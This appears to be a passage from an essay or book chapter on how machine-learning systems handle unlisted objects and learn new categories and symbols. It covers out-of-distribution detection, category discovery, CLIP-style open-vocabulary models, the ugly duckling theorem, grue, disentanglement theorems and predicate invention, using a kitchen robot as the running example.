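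Some newer driving systems depend less on labels. One design uses an occupancy map, which divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each is filled. The planner can avoid a filled cell whatever it contains, so the fallen tree needs no symbol. Another design, end-to-end driving, trains a network to go from camera images to a planned path without assigning everything in the scene to a listed category. Neither design makes categories unnecessary. A child standing on the kerb and a litter bin beside her both fill a few motionless cells, but only the child may run into the road. An end-to-end network may learn that difference, but it has no explicit rules for engineers to read.

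### An "unknown" option

The most direct fix is to let the classifier reject an input. In *open-set recognition*, a system classifies objects from the listed categories and rejects all others as unknown. *Out-of-distribution detection* is the closely related task of recognizing inputs that don't come from the same source as the training data. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

Most detectors leave the classifier as it is and calculate one number for each input, such as the highest softmax probability or the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and those of the training examples. If the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the system rejects the input. If cups are a listed category and whisks are not, a strict threshold rejects many cups, while a lenient one accepts whisks. To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold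 so that 95% of the pictures of listed objects pass, and measure how many pictures of unlisted objects pass.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) made an unusually hard test from mistakes in ImageNet. They examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier re-annotation had not matched to any of the 1,000 standard categories, and confirmed that 655 show something identifiable that is not on the list. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. Every classifier tested on the full validation set has therefore been given at least 655 images for which none of the available categories was correct.

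The study combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors, and the best combination accepted 64.4% of these new images as listed objects. Detectors did much better on older tests. One strong classifier, with the best detector for each test, accepted 1.2% of a set of plant pictures and 16.9% of a carefully cleaned mixed collection, but 65.0% of the new images. The new images all come from cases that had already misled human annotators, and more than half show a close relative of the category in the original label, so they are not a typical sample of unlisted objects. However, a robot is most likely to mishandle an unlisted object with confidence when it closely resembles a listed one.

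Even the 95% setting can be impractical. Suppose the kitchen robot meets 2,000 listed objects and 20 unlisted ones in a month. It will reject 100 of the listed objects and, if it accepts 64.4% of the unlisted ones, only about seven of those. Its owner would get about 107 requests for help, 100 of them for objects on the list.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better versions of these detectors won't solve the problem, because they measure uncertainty or distance, and neither is the same as being outside the training distribution. A classifier may be unsure whether a wide, shallow cup is a `cup` or a `bowl`, although the right label is on the list, and it may confidently label a whisk `cup`. The internal representation of an oddly shaped cup may be far from those of the training examples, while that of an unlisted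 object, such as a measuring jug, may be close to them. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and training on examples of unlisted objects do not remove this mismatch.

The objection is a convincing reason not to expect an error-free detector, but a robot may not need one. It could reasonably handle a doubtful cup and an unknown object in the same way, by moving slowly and asking its owner, and measuring uncertainty then makes sense. The objection matters more if the robot is supposed to learn from what it rejects, because a set of rejected pictures that shows mostly odd cups is a poor basis for new categories.

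### Sorting the unknown objects into new categories

A robot that rejects a whisk because it fits no known category will keep rejecting whisks unless it can form a category for them. Vaze and colleagues (2022) defined a task of this kind in *Generalized Category Discovery*. The system gets a set of labelled images and a set of unlabelled ones, which include all the labelled categories as well as new ones. It has to assign the familiar objects to their known categories and sort the rest into new groups. An older version of the task, novel category discovery, assumed that the unlabelled images contained no familiar categories, which is rarely true of what a robot's camera records.

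A typical method first trains a network to turn images into vectors, lists of numbers that act as positions in a space. Training moves the vectors for two altered copies of the same picture close together, and does the same for pictures that share a label. The method then looks for clusters among the vectors. The cluster containing the labelled cups is `cup`, and a dense cluster with no labelled members becomes a new category. If the robot has photographed 60 whisks and 40 ladles, the method may find a new cluster for each.

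The survey *Category Discovery* (2025) lists methods that continue to find categories as more data arrive. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) extends category discovery to video and argues that, in driving and surveillance, the categories seen in training rarely cover everything a system will encounter.

The experiments usually give the system more help than a robot would have. According to *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026), researchers commonly assume that the total number of categories is known. A robot would have to estimate it, and if the estimate were too low, it would group whisks with ladles. *Labeled Data Selection for Category Discovery* (2024) notes that even the type of the new categories may be unknown in advance, and shows that the designer can significantly improve discovery through a better choice of labelled images, without changing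 the algorithm.

A more basic difficulty is that the task never defines what counts as a category. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) observes that researchers can overlook this as long as the new categories are about as fine-grained as the old ones. If people have labelled the crockery only as `cup`, `bowl` and `plate`, the labels are little help in deciding whether balloon whisks and flat whisks are one kind of object or two. The same images often allow several equally valid groupings.

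A discovered category also has no name. The labelled images tie the output for cups to the word `cup`, but the outputs for new categories are interchangeable numbers, so the whisks could be group 4 in one training run and group 5 in the next. The planner can work without names, but it has no rules about group 4. The robot's owner can't ask for an object from that group until somebody looks at the pictures and identifies what they show.

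### Models that accept any phrase

An *open-vocabulary model* takes its category names from text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made this approach popular. It has two networks, one for images and one for text. They were trained on pictures and captions from the internet to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. To classify an image, a user writes a list of phrases, such as "a photo of a cup", and the model selects the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's.

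The model usually compares the phrases with a softmax, dividing each similarity by a small constant, often 0.01, before taking exponentials. If an image of a cup has similarities of 0.30 to "cup", 0.27 to "bowl" and 0.20 to "plate", the scores are 30, 27 and 20, and "cup" gets a probability of 95%. If an image of a whisk has similarities of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.10 to the same phrases, the differences are the same, so "cup" gets 95% again. The model may well have learned what a whisk looks like, but it can't choose "whisk" because the word isn't on the list.

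Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured this effect on six classifiers, including CLIP. They tested each ImageNet picture twice, once with all 1,000 category names available and once without the correct name, so that every answer in the second test was wrong. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first test, about half of all accepted answers were errors from the second. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct kept less than 12% of the correct ones. These figures assume that pictures with and without a correct option are equally common. In a kitchen where nearly everything was on the list, a larger share of the accepted answers would be right, but an unlisted whisk would be just as likely as before to be accepted as a cup.

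Miller and colleagues tried to solve this by adding many names from WordNet, a large database of English words. Both ordinary accuracy and the ability to reject unlisted objects got worse, because each extra name is another possible mistake. They also tried adding nonsense words such as "braxl" and counting an image as unknown if it matched one of them best. For one model, ImageBind, 2,500 nonsense words cut the number of errors on unlisted objects from 50,000 to 22,872. But the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some listed objects also matched a nonsense word best.

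Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and better-chosen words. They scored each image by the share of its total similarity that went to the 1,000 listed names rather than to a second list of "negative" names, and rejected images with a low share. The table shows the percentage of images of unlisted objects that passed when 95% of images of listed objects passed.

| Negative names | Average of eight models | SigLIP 2, the best model |
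|---|---|---|
| None (best other detector) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 names from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The 522 correct names | 13.8% | 6.0% |

For the third row, a language model proposed 20 close relatives of each listed category, such as similar breeds or instruments. These names worked much better than the WordNet words, which an algorithm selected for being unlike anything on the list. The last row tests what the models can distinguish, since no real system would have the correct names in advance. Given those names, most of the models could separate nearly all the unlisted objects from the listed ones, so they had evidently learned the visual differences. The correct list was also much shorter than the others, which may partly explain its advantage. But merging the WordNet words with the language model's names made the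 list about 5,000 names longer and changed the average by only 0.2 points, so length probably matters less than whether the right name is present.

### Who proposes the phrase

Open-vocabulary models remove the fixed list of labels, which is a large improvement for everyday objects. The kitchen robot's owner can add "whisk" in a few seconds. But the model scores only the phrases it receives, so a person or another program still has to think of "whisk".

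A language model can generate a list of likely phrases beforehand, as in the experiment with 19,600 names. A model that handles both images and text can instead describe the picture directly, without a list. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their annotators such descriptions, written by GPT-5.4, along with reverse image search results. Together, these were enough to identify fish species and dog breeds that the first annotators had got wrong. The experts still could not settle on a label for 980 of the 2,597 images, some of which were too damaged or unclear to show anything definite. Some robot systems already use a vision-language model to propose predicates as well as object names.

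These methods work best for distinctions that people have already put into words. Suppose a few of the robot's mugs have a glaze that makes them slip out of its gripper, and the camera can detect the glaze's faint sheen. The robot needs to treat these mugs as a category, but there is no common word for them. The owner could type "mug with a slippery glaze", but only after noticing which mugs kept falling. The model might also fail to connect the phrase with the mugs' appearance, because few captions on the internet mention how well a robot can grip a mug. Foundation models have already been uneven in this way, labelling the features of birds far more accurately than those of simple coloured shapes.

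A query can also be a vector that doesn't come from a phrase. Miller and colleagues, for example, also used random vectors as negative queries. Similarly, the robot could average the image vectors of the mugs it had dropped and compare new mugs with that average. This would work if the image network's vectors preserved the sheen, which is uncertain because the network learned from captions that seldom depended on sheen. The category would then come from the robot's own experience instead of its owner's vocabulary. But the robot would also need some reason to group the dropped mugs together, which an image model doesn't supply.

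### What a new symbol requires of the reasoner

A new symbol has no effect on what a robot does until a rule uses it, however accurate the detector is. Suppose the robot's detector now recognizes a stack of plates and outputs `stack`. If no rule in the planner mentions `stack`, the robot will still make six trips to the cupboard.

One rule is rarely enough. The planner needs a rule that the gripper can lift a stack from below, another that a stack of 20 plates may be too heavy, and a third that when a stack moves, every plate in it moves too. Without the third rule, the robot could carry a stack of six plates to the cupboard while its memory still lists each plate as on the table, and it might then go back for them.

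An "unknown" symbol needs rules as well. In the program that adds handwritten digits, a programmer could add `not_a_digit` as an eleventh value so that the network could reject a picture of a letter. But the rule that defines the sum adds two numbers, so it cannot add 4 and `not_a_digit`. The programmer has to decide whether the program should skip the image, ask a person or report an error. In Tempe, the designers had made such a decision for "other", and it was wrong for a moving object.

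A planner can apply an old symbol's rules to a new symbol. If it has rules for utensils, the single statement that every whisk is a utensil lets it wash whisks and put them in the right drawer. This can save programmers a lot of work, and a language model could suggest many of the links. But the new category may also inherit rules that don't suit it. If someone adds `paper_plate` and states that every paper plate is a plate, the robot will put paper plates in the dishwasher. To prevent that, somebody has to write an exception, or the robot has to learn one by observing what the dishwasher does to paper plates.

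## Why sense data alone do not settle the categories

The kitchen robot would need far less help if it could learn its own categories by looking at enough kitchens. It could photograph everything it saw, group the things that look alike and give each group a symbol. There are proofs that no learner can do this without some assumption about which similarities matter. The assumption need not be a list of symbols written by people, though, and much of the dispute is about how little must be assumed.

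### Four objects and sixteen properties

The physicist Satosi Watanabe derived the *ugly duckling theorem* in 1969. It is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Suppose a kitchen contains only a cup, a bowl, a plate and a whisk. Each object either has a given property or lacks it, so a property can apply to the four objects in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. One way to measure the similarity of two objects is to count the properties they share. Each of the other two objects may have or lack a property that the cup and the bowl share, so the cup and the bowl share 2 × 2 = 4 properties. By the same calculation, the cup and the whisk also share four.

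| Properties shared by the cup and the bowl | Properties shared by the cup and the whisk |
|---|---|
| True of the cup and bowl only | True of the cup and whisk only |
| True of the cup, bowl and plate | True of the cup, whisk and plate |
| True of the cup, bowl and whisk | True of the cup, whisk and bowl |
| True of all four | True of all four |

If every subset of four objects, including a cup, a bowl and a whisk, counts as a property that its members share, then each of the six pairs shares exactly four properties. By this measure, the cup is no more like the bowl than like the whisk. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

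The argument has three premises: properties that apply to the same objects count as one, every possible property counts, and all of them count equally. Most people would object to counting every possible property, because "holds liquid" seems natural while "is the cup or the whisk" seems contrived. But what seems contrived depends on the properties a person starts with. Suppose Anna starts with "holds liquid" and "metal", and Ben starts with "holds liquid" and "matched", where an object is matched if it holds liquid and is metal, or if neither is true of it. Anna thinks "matched" is an artificial combination. Ben can say the same of "metal", because his definition of it is just as short: an object is metal if it holds liquid and is matched, or if neither is true of it.

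How similar two things are depends on how much weight each property gets. The psychologists Murphy and Medin (1985) pointed out that a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kg, less than 10,001 kg, and so on without end, yet people ignore these shared properties. A robot also has a weighting from the start, since its camera records colour at every pixel but nothing about how heavy things are. This weighting isn't very good, because turning off the lamp changes nearly every pixel in a picture of a cup, while replacing the cup with a bowl changes only the pixels in and around the cup.

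### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a new colour word, "grue". With 2030 as the cut-off date, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first examined in 2031 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

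Goodman's word "grue" describes things that are green if someone examines them before 2030 and blue otherwise, and his word "bleen" swaps the two colours. He argued that the date in the definition is no reason to reject "grue", because somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". For that person, green things are grue if someone examines them before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman preferred "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". This helps a community that already uses words, but not a robot that starts with no vocabulary.

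Engineers avoid the problem by not giving an image classifier the date, so it can't represent grue. This works well, but it is an inductive bias that the engineers built in, and it doesn't exclude every bad category. For example, a self-driving car can still learn to stop for wet roads instead of red lights.

### Recovering the factors behind an image

Modern learning systems detect patterns in how often different images occur. Many researchers hoped these patterns would reveal the separate factors behind the images, such as the position of an object and the brightness of the light. A representation is *disentangled* if each of its numbers follows one factor, so dimming the light changes only one number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can guarantee a disentangled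 representation from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

Their theorem concerns two or more factors, z₁ to z_d, that vary independently, so that their joint density is the product of the separate densities. For any such factors there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two features:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere).

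For an example, let z₁ be the position of a cup along a counter and z₂ the brightness of the light. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they are independent and follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so a scatter plot of the two factors is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

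u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Suppose pictures of a cup vary only in the cup's position and the brightness of the light, which are independent normal variables with the same spread. Then u = (position + brightness)/√2 and v = (position − brightness)/√2 are also independent normal variables with that spread. A high u means a cup far to the right in bright light, and a high v means a cup far to the right in dim light. A model that uses u and v can produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, because it can recover the position as (u + v)/√2 and the brightness as (u − v)/√2. Even unlimited pictures therefore provide no evidence for position and brightness over u and v. Yet dimming the light changes both u and v, so a learner that uses them has not separated the factors.

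The theorem also covers factors that are not normally distributed. One can stretch each factor until it follows a normal distribution, rotate the result and then undo the stretching.

Disentanglement may still succeed in practice. The theorem allows for any process that could have produced the images, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for a bias toward the true factors in six existing methods. They trained each method on seven collections of simple images, using six settings and 50 random starting points per setting, for a total of 12,600 networks.

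The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Some networks did well, but the study found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Settings chosen because they scored well on one collection and one measure of disentanglement matched or beat random settings on another collection and measure in just 54.9% of trials. The methods date from 2018 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about what a newer method might achieve, but the theorem applies to any method that uses only separate, unlabelled images.

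### One set of images, four correct groupings

Even a learner that had the right factors would have to decide which of them to group by. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, illustrated this choice with Clevr-4, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains one to ten objects, all with the same shape, colour and texture. A program chose the shape, colour, texture and number of objects independently and at random, with ten options for each. The images can therefore be correctly grouped into ten categories in four ways, by shape, colour, texture or count, and knowing an image's category in one grouping does not help predict its category in another.

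Vaze and colleagues took ten pretrained networks and used a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort each network's image vectors into ten clusters. The table shows the percentage of images that matched each grouping for three of the networks. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Network | Shape | Colour | Texture | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, trained on 142 million images | 98.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
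| CLIP | 78.7 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures | 13.5 | 64.7 | 15.1 | 13.9 |

Nine of the ten networks favoured shape, and only MAE favoured colour. The training tasks probably explain the difference. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture, which requires getting the colour right, whereas networks such as DINOv2 learn to produce similar vectors for altered copies of a picture, including copies with changed colours. Even a better network could not have scored well in all four columns, because a single set of clusters can match only one of four independent groupings.

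Labels for half the categories were enough to indicate which grouping people wanted. With these labels, a category discovery method starting from DINOv2 scored 99.9% on shape, 87.4% on colour and 76.5% on texture. It scored only 51.3% on count, where a small network with no pretraining scored 67.6%, so the bias from pretraining remained. A current model that handles both images and text could presumably sort the scenes by colour if a user asked it to, but then the request would determine the grouping.

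### How many variables, and which ones

Sense data do settle some questions. A learner in the cup example can tell that two variables produced the pictures, since rotating the axes doesn't change their number, but not whether those variables were position and brightness or u and v.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, used this fact on videos of nine physical systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames. They wanted to automate the choice of which quantities to put in the columns, which people had made for BACON. Each video frame contains 49,152 numbers. A network received two consecutive frames, because a single frame doesn't show speed, compressed them into a much shorter vector, and used that vector to predict the next two frames. Chen and colleagues then estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors, much as Pope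 and colleagues did for photographs, and trained another network to compress each vector into as many variables as the estimated dimension.

The method found two variables for a single pendulum, four for a double pendulum and six for a double pendulum with an elastic arm, which agrees with physics. But Chen and colleagues had rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because they knew from physics, not from the videos, that positions and velocities come in pairs.

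The data still did not determine which variables to use. Physicists usually describe a pendulum by its angle and angular velocity, but the sum and difference of the two would describe it just as completely. The network's own variables for the single pendulum contained the usual information. A small extra network could calculate the angle from them with an error of about 6 degrees, but only after training on examples labelled with the angle.

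Later work has added preferences to narrow the choice of variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) looks for variables that change smoothly over time. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) measures how much the discovered variables reveal about the ones people use, and how well a formula can express the relation.

### Time, actions and pairs of pictures

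The best reply to the disentanglement theorem is that robots receive more than unlabelled images in random order. Locatello and colleagues themselves recommended using the order of images in time, interaction with the scene, and weak labels. *Causal representation learning* is the study of when such extra information makes hidden factors, and the causal relations between them, identifiable. A factor is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling.

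In the cup example, data over time can be enough to separate position from brightness. Suppose the cup moves slowly and the light flickers, so that from one video frame to the next, position has a correlation of 0.9 and brightness has a correlation of 0.1. Position in one frame still doesn't help predict brightness in the next. But the covariance between u in one frame and v in the next is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. A learner that requires its variables to be unrelated both within and across frames will therefore reject u and v, along with every other rotation that mixes the factors. This works only because the factors change at different speeds. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero and every rotation would meet the requirement.

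The calculation covers only rotations. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) proved a result for factors that combine in more complicated ways, but they made stronger assumptions about how the factors' statistics vary over time.

Actions can also settle the choice of variables. If the robot dims the light by one standard deviation, u falls by 0.71 and v rises by 0.71, while position stays the same. A learner that assumes each action affects one factor can therefore rule out u and v. If the robot always pushed the cup while dimming the light, the assumption would be false and could lead the learner to the wrong variables. Weak labels work similarly. The robot's owner might mark pairs of pictures in which the cup has not moved, without saying where it is. Position is the same in both pictures of a pair, while u and v differ if the light has changed.

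These replies are strong because the designer does not have to know what is in the kitchen. The assumption that different things change at different speeds is much weaker than a list containing `cup` and `bowl`. But finding the factors does not determine the categories. A robot could measure the width and depth of every dish perfectly and still have no reason to put the boundary between `cup` and `bowl` at one point rather than another.

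### Groupings that save space

Compression offers a way to draw such boundaries, because a good category lets a learner describe many objects briefly without losing much. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, score a grouping of N items by adding two costs:

L = [log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + β × spread

n_c is the number of items in group c. The part in brackets is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is, so it grows as the groups get smaller. The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. A lower L is better, and β sets the weight of the spread.

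Take four dishes with diameters of 8, 9, 24 and 25 cm, and set β to 1.

| Grouping | Bits | Spread (cm²) | L in centimetres | L in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 64.25 | 64.25 | 0.006 |
| 8 with 9, and 24 with 25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.000 |
| 8 with 24, and 9 with 25 | 1 | 64 | 65 | 1.006 |
| Each dish alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In centimetres, the best grouping puts the two small dishes together and the two large ones together. In metres, the best choice is a single group. Changing the unit has the same effect as changing β, and the designer has to choose both. The designer also chose to measure diameter and ignore colour. The data do rule out some groupings, because two groups that mix small and large dishes are worse than two groups separated by size, for any unit and any positive β.

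A preference for short descriptions also counts against "grue", at least in a language that has the word "green". Defenders of compression can point out that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translation program. With enough data, this difference usually stops mattering. It still matters for "green" and "grue", because both fit everything observed before 2030 equally well, so only the choice of language favors one over the other.

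Shani and colleagues used their score to compare human categories with those of more than 40 language models. The human data came from 1970s psychology experiments and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. When k-means sorted a model's word vectors into the same number of clusters, the match with human categories averaged about 0.55 in the best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small older model, BERT-large, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size.

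The models did worse on differences within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was, and for most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. These tests used the models' internal vectors, so they don't show which bird a model would call more typical if asked.

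The models' clusters also had a lower L than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude from this that language models compress aggressively while people keep more nuance. But the comparison favors the models' clusters, because k-means chooses clusters that keep the spread of a model's vectors low, and that spread is part of L. Categories that people formed for other reasons would probably have a higher L even if the model represented them well.

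People also categorize in different ways, so human categories are not a single, fixed target. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, review evidence that some people compare a new object with a typical member of a category, some compare it with particular examples they remember, and others do both. The broad agreement between language models and people does not show that sense data lead to human categories, because the models learn from text in which people have already used those categories.

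### Do networks converge on the same picture of the world?

If networks with different training all came to treat the same things as similar, this would suggest that the structure of the world leads to one way of organizing it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening. Photographs and sentences are records of the same world, and a network has to capture more of that world as it takes on more tasks. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so capable networks should become more alike. Large networks are also more likely to express the best representation, if there is one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that most well-trained models tend towards simple, structured solutions, but its argument assumes that a unique, consistent mechanism generates the data.

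Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many pairs were on both lists. The overlap was larger for language models that were better at predicting text, even though they had not been trained on pictures. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more like one another.

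Later tests support a weaker claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise just because networks get larger. Longer vectors produce more chance similarity, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the data pairs many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them.

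Even this agreement may be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, a vision model and a language model may both pick a car as the neighbour of a car because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raised the number of candidates to 15 million, and the overlap between the vision and language models' ten-neighbour lists fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With more candidates, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the number of candidates grew. The overlap between vision and language models was still far above chance, and it persisted when the lists grew in proportion to the collection, so the models share broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also found that the gain in agreement from stronger language models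 levels off for recent ones. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) had already described most of the evidence as coarse-grained.

There is also no consensus on what the networks would be converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations align but rejects the platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

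Networks could also agree because they share human data and training methods. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, mostly for things that interest them, and engineers train many networks in similar ways. On Clevr-4, nine networks agreed on grouping by shape, although grouping by colour was equally correct. A shared human bias may suit a household robot, but agreement that comes from it is weak evidence that a learner with other sensors and needs would form the same categories.

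*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further objection, known to philosophers as the disjunction problem. Suppose part of the robot's network becomes active for cups and sometimes for small bowls. It might represent cups and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "cup or small bowl" and always be right. Measuring the similarity between networks cannot settle which, because two networks could match perfectly under either description. The paper suggests looking at the tasks a system uses its representations for. If the robot relies on this activity to choose something with a handle, a small bowl without one is a mistake. If it only needs something that holds soup, the bowl is a correct choice.

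## Learning symbols together with the rules that use them

When the data allow several groupings, a learner can prefer the one that gives it the simplest rules. For example, a symbol for "holds soup" is worth adding if it lets a robot replace ten rules about cups, mugs and bowls with one. To choose symbols this way, a system has to learn them together with the rules. Researchers first did this with data that already consisted of symbols, and later with images.

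### Inventing "parent"

*Inductive logic programming* is the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. The learner receives some background facts, positive examples that its rules must cover, and negative examples that they must not. A survey of the field, *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), illustrates predicate invention with the classic case of grandparents. The background facts state who is whose mother or father. If the learner can use only these two predicates, it needs four rules (`:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and anything capitalized stands for a person):

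```
grandparent(Old, Young) :- mother(Old, Mid), mother(Mid, Young).
grandparent(Old, Young) :- mother(Old, Mid), father(Mid, Young).
grandparent(Old, Young) :- father(Old, Mid), mother(Mid, Young).
grandparent(Old, Young) :- father(Old, Mid), father(Mid, Young).
```

If it can invent a predicate, three are enough:

```
grandparent(Old, Young) :- inv(Old, Mid), inv(Mid, Young).
inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
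inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
```

The name `inv` is a placeholder, but a reader can see that it means "parent". The first version has 12 statements and the second has seven. The difference grows with each generation, since adding great-grandparents would take eight rules without `inv` and one with it.

Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, call an invention useful if it leads to a better solution, such as a shorter one, and necessary if there is no solution without it. Whether an invention is necessary or only useful can depend on limits that people set. Cropper and Morel's experiments allowed at most three rules. Under that limit, a learner could not write the four-rule definition, so `inv` would be necessary.

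Something similar probably explains a result in *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025). On tasks about how influence spreads through a network, learning without inventing predicates failed on all but the simplest. Yet the paper's example of a true concept, a node two links away from one with a high score, needs only the supplied predicates `edge` and `score`, so the learners presumably failed because they could not write rules of that form. Inventing predicates was not enough to solve these tasks either, because a separate program had to find the threshold for a high score.

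### From inverse resolution to language models

Muggleton and Buntine introduced predicate invention in 1988. Their method reverses resolution, a standard step that derives a new rule from two others. For example, the conditions in the first two rules for `grandparent` both begin with `mother(Old, Mid)` and differ only in what follows. The learner can replace the part that differs with `inv(Mid, Young)` and define `inv` with one rule for each alternative. The original rules then follow from the new ones. Deciding when to do this and how many arguments the new predicate should have is harder. Cropper and Morel note that nobody showed these early methods would always find a solution if there was one.

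Metagol, a system from 2015, relies on rule templates that a person supplies. One template is `P(A, B) :- Q(A, C), R(C, B)`, in which Metagol can replace P, Q and R with known predicates or new ones. Suppose it has to learn how to drop the first four items of a list, and its only predicate, `tail`, drops one. It can invent a predicate that drops two and apply it twice. But Metagol can't find a solution that needs a template the person left out.

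Cropper and Morel's system, POPPI, needs no templates. It writes a complete set of rules, tests it on the examples and uses any failure to narrow the search. If the rules cover a negative example, POPPI discards every more general set, because those would cover it too. If the rules miss a positive example, it discards every more specific set. Cropper and Morel report that inventing symbols greatly improved learning on tasks designed to benefit from it and did little harm when it was unnecessary.

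Readers still had to work out what each `inv` meant. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked language models to suggest names, with promising results on a few handwritten sets of rules. Better names make predicates easier for people to reuse.

In *ADVENT* (2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues used language models to invent predicates. A model proposes a predicate from a few examples and defines it in the programming language Prolog. Prolog runs the definition on positive and negative examples, and the model uses the results to revise its proposal. Aleph, an older rule learner, then searches for rules that use the new predicates. The task was to learn nine kinds of poker hand, such as a pair or a straight. Yu and colleagues disguised the hands as trains so that the models would not recognize poker. Each card became a carriage, with a shape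 for its suit and a load number for its rank. They supplied only three predicates, which gave the carriages of a train, their shapes and their loads.

The system found the correct rule in 80% of trials, averaged over seven language models. It succeeded in 58% without the Prolog checks, and in 73% when the models criticized their own proposals instead. Aleph alone learned none of the nine concepts when the cards had no fixed order.

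That zero makes the improvement look larger than it is. Aleph does not support predicate invention, and the study did not test POPPI or Metagol. Aleph also had no way to require that two cards differ, which is necessary to define a pair as two different cards of the same rank. The language models wrote `C1 \= C2`, Prolog for "C1 is not C2", and used comparison and arithmetic to define a straight. They therefore contributed basic operations that nobody had given Aleph, as well as new combinations of the three predicates.

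The system also stored its inventions for later tasks. Without this store, the success rate fell from 80% to 67%. The store raised success on straight flushes by 31 percentage points, since a straight flush combines two concepts the system had already encountered. But it lowered success on plain flushes by nine points, perhaps because it gave the models more irrelevant predicates.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that the claim that language models solve predicate invention is a research programme rather than a completed result. It adds that a formal check can show that a new predicate is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it matches a real regularity in nature.

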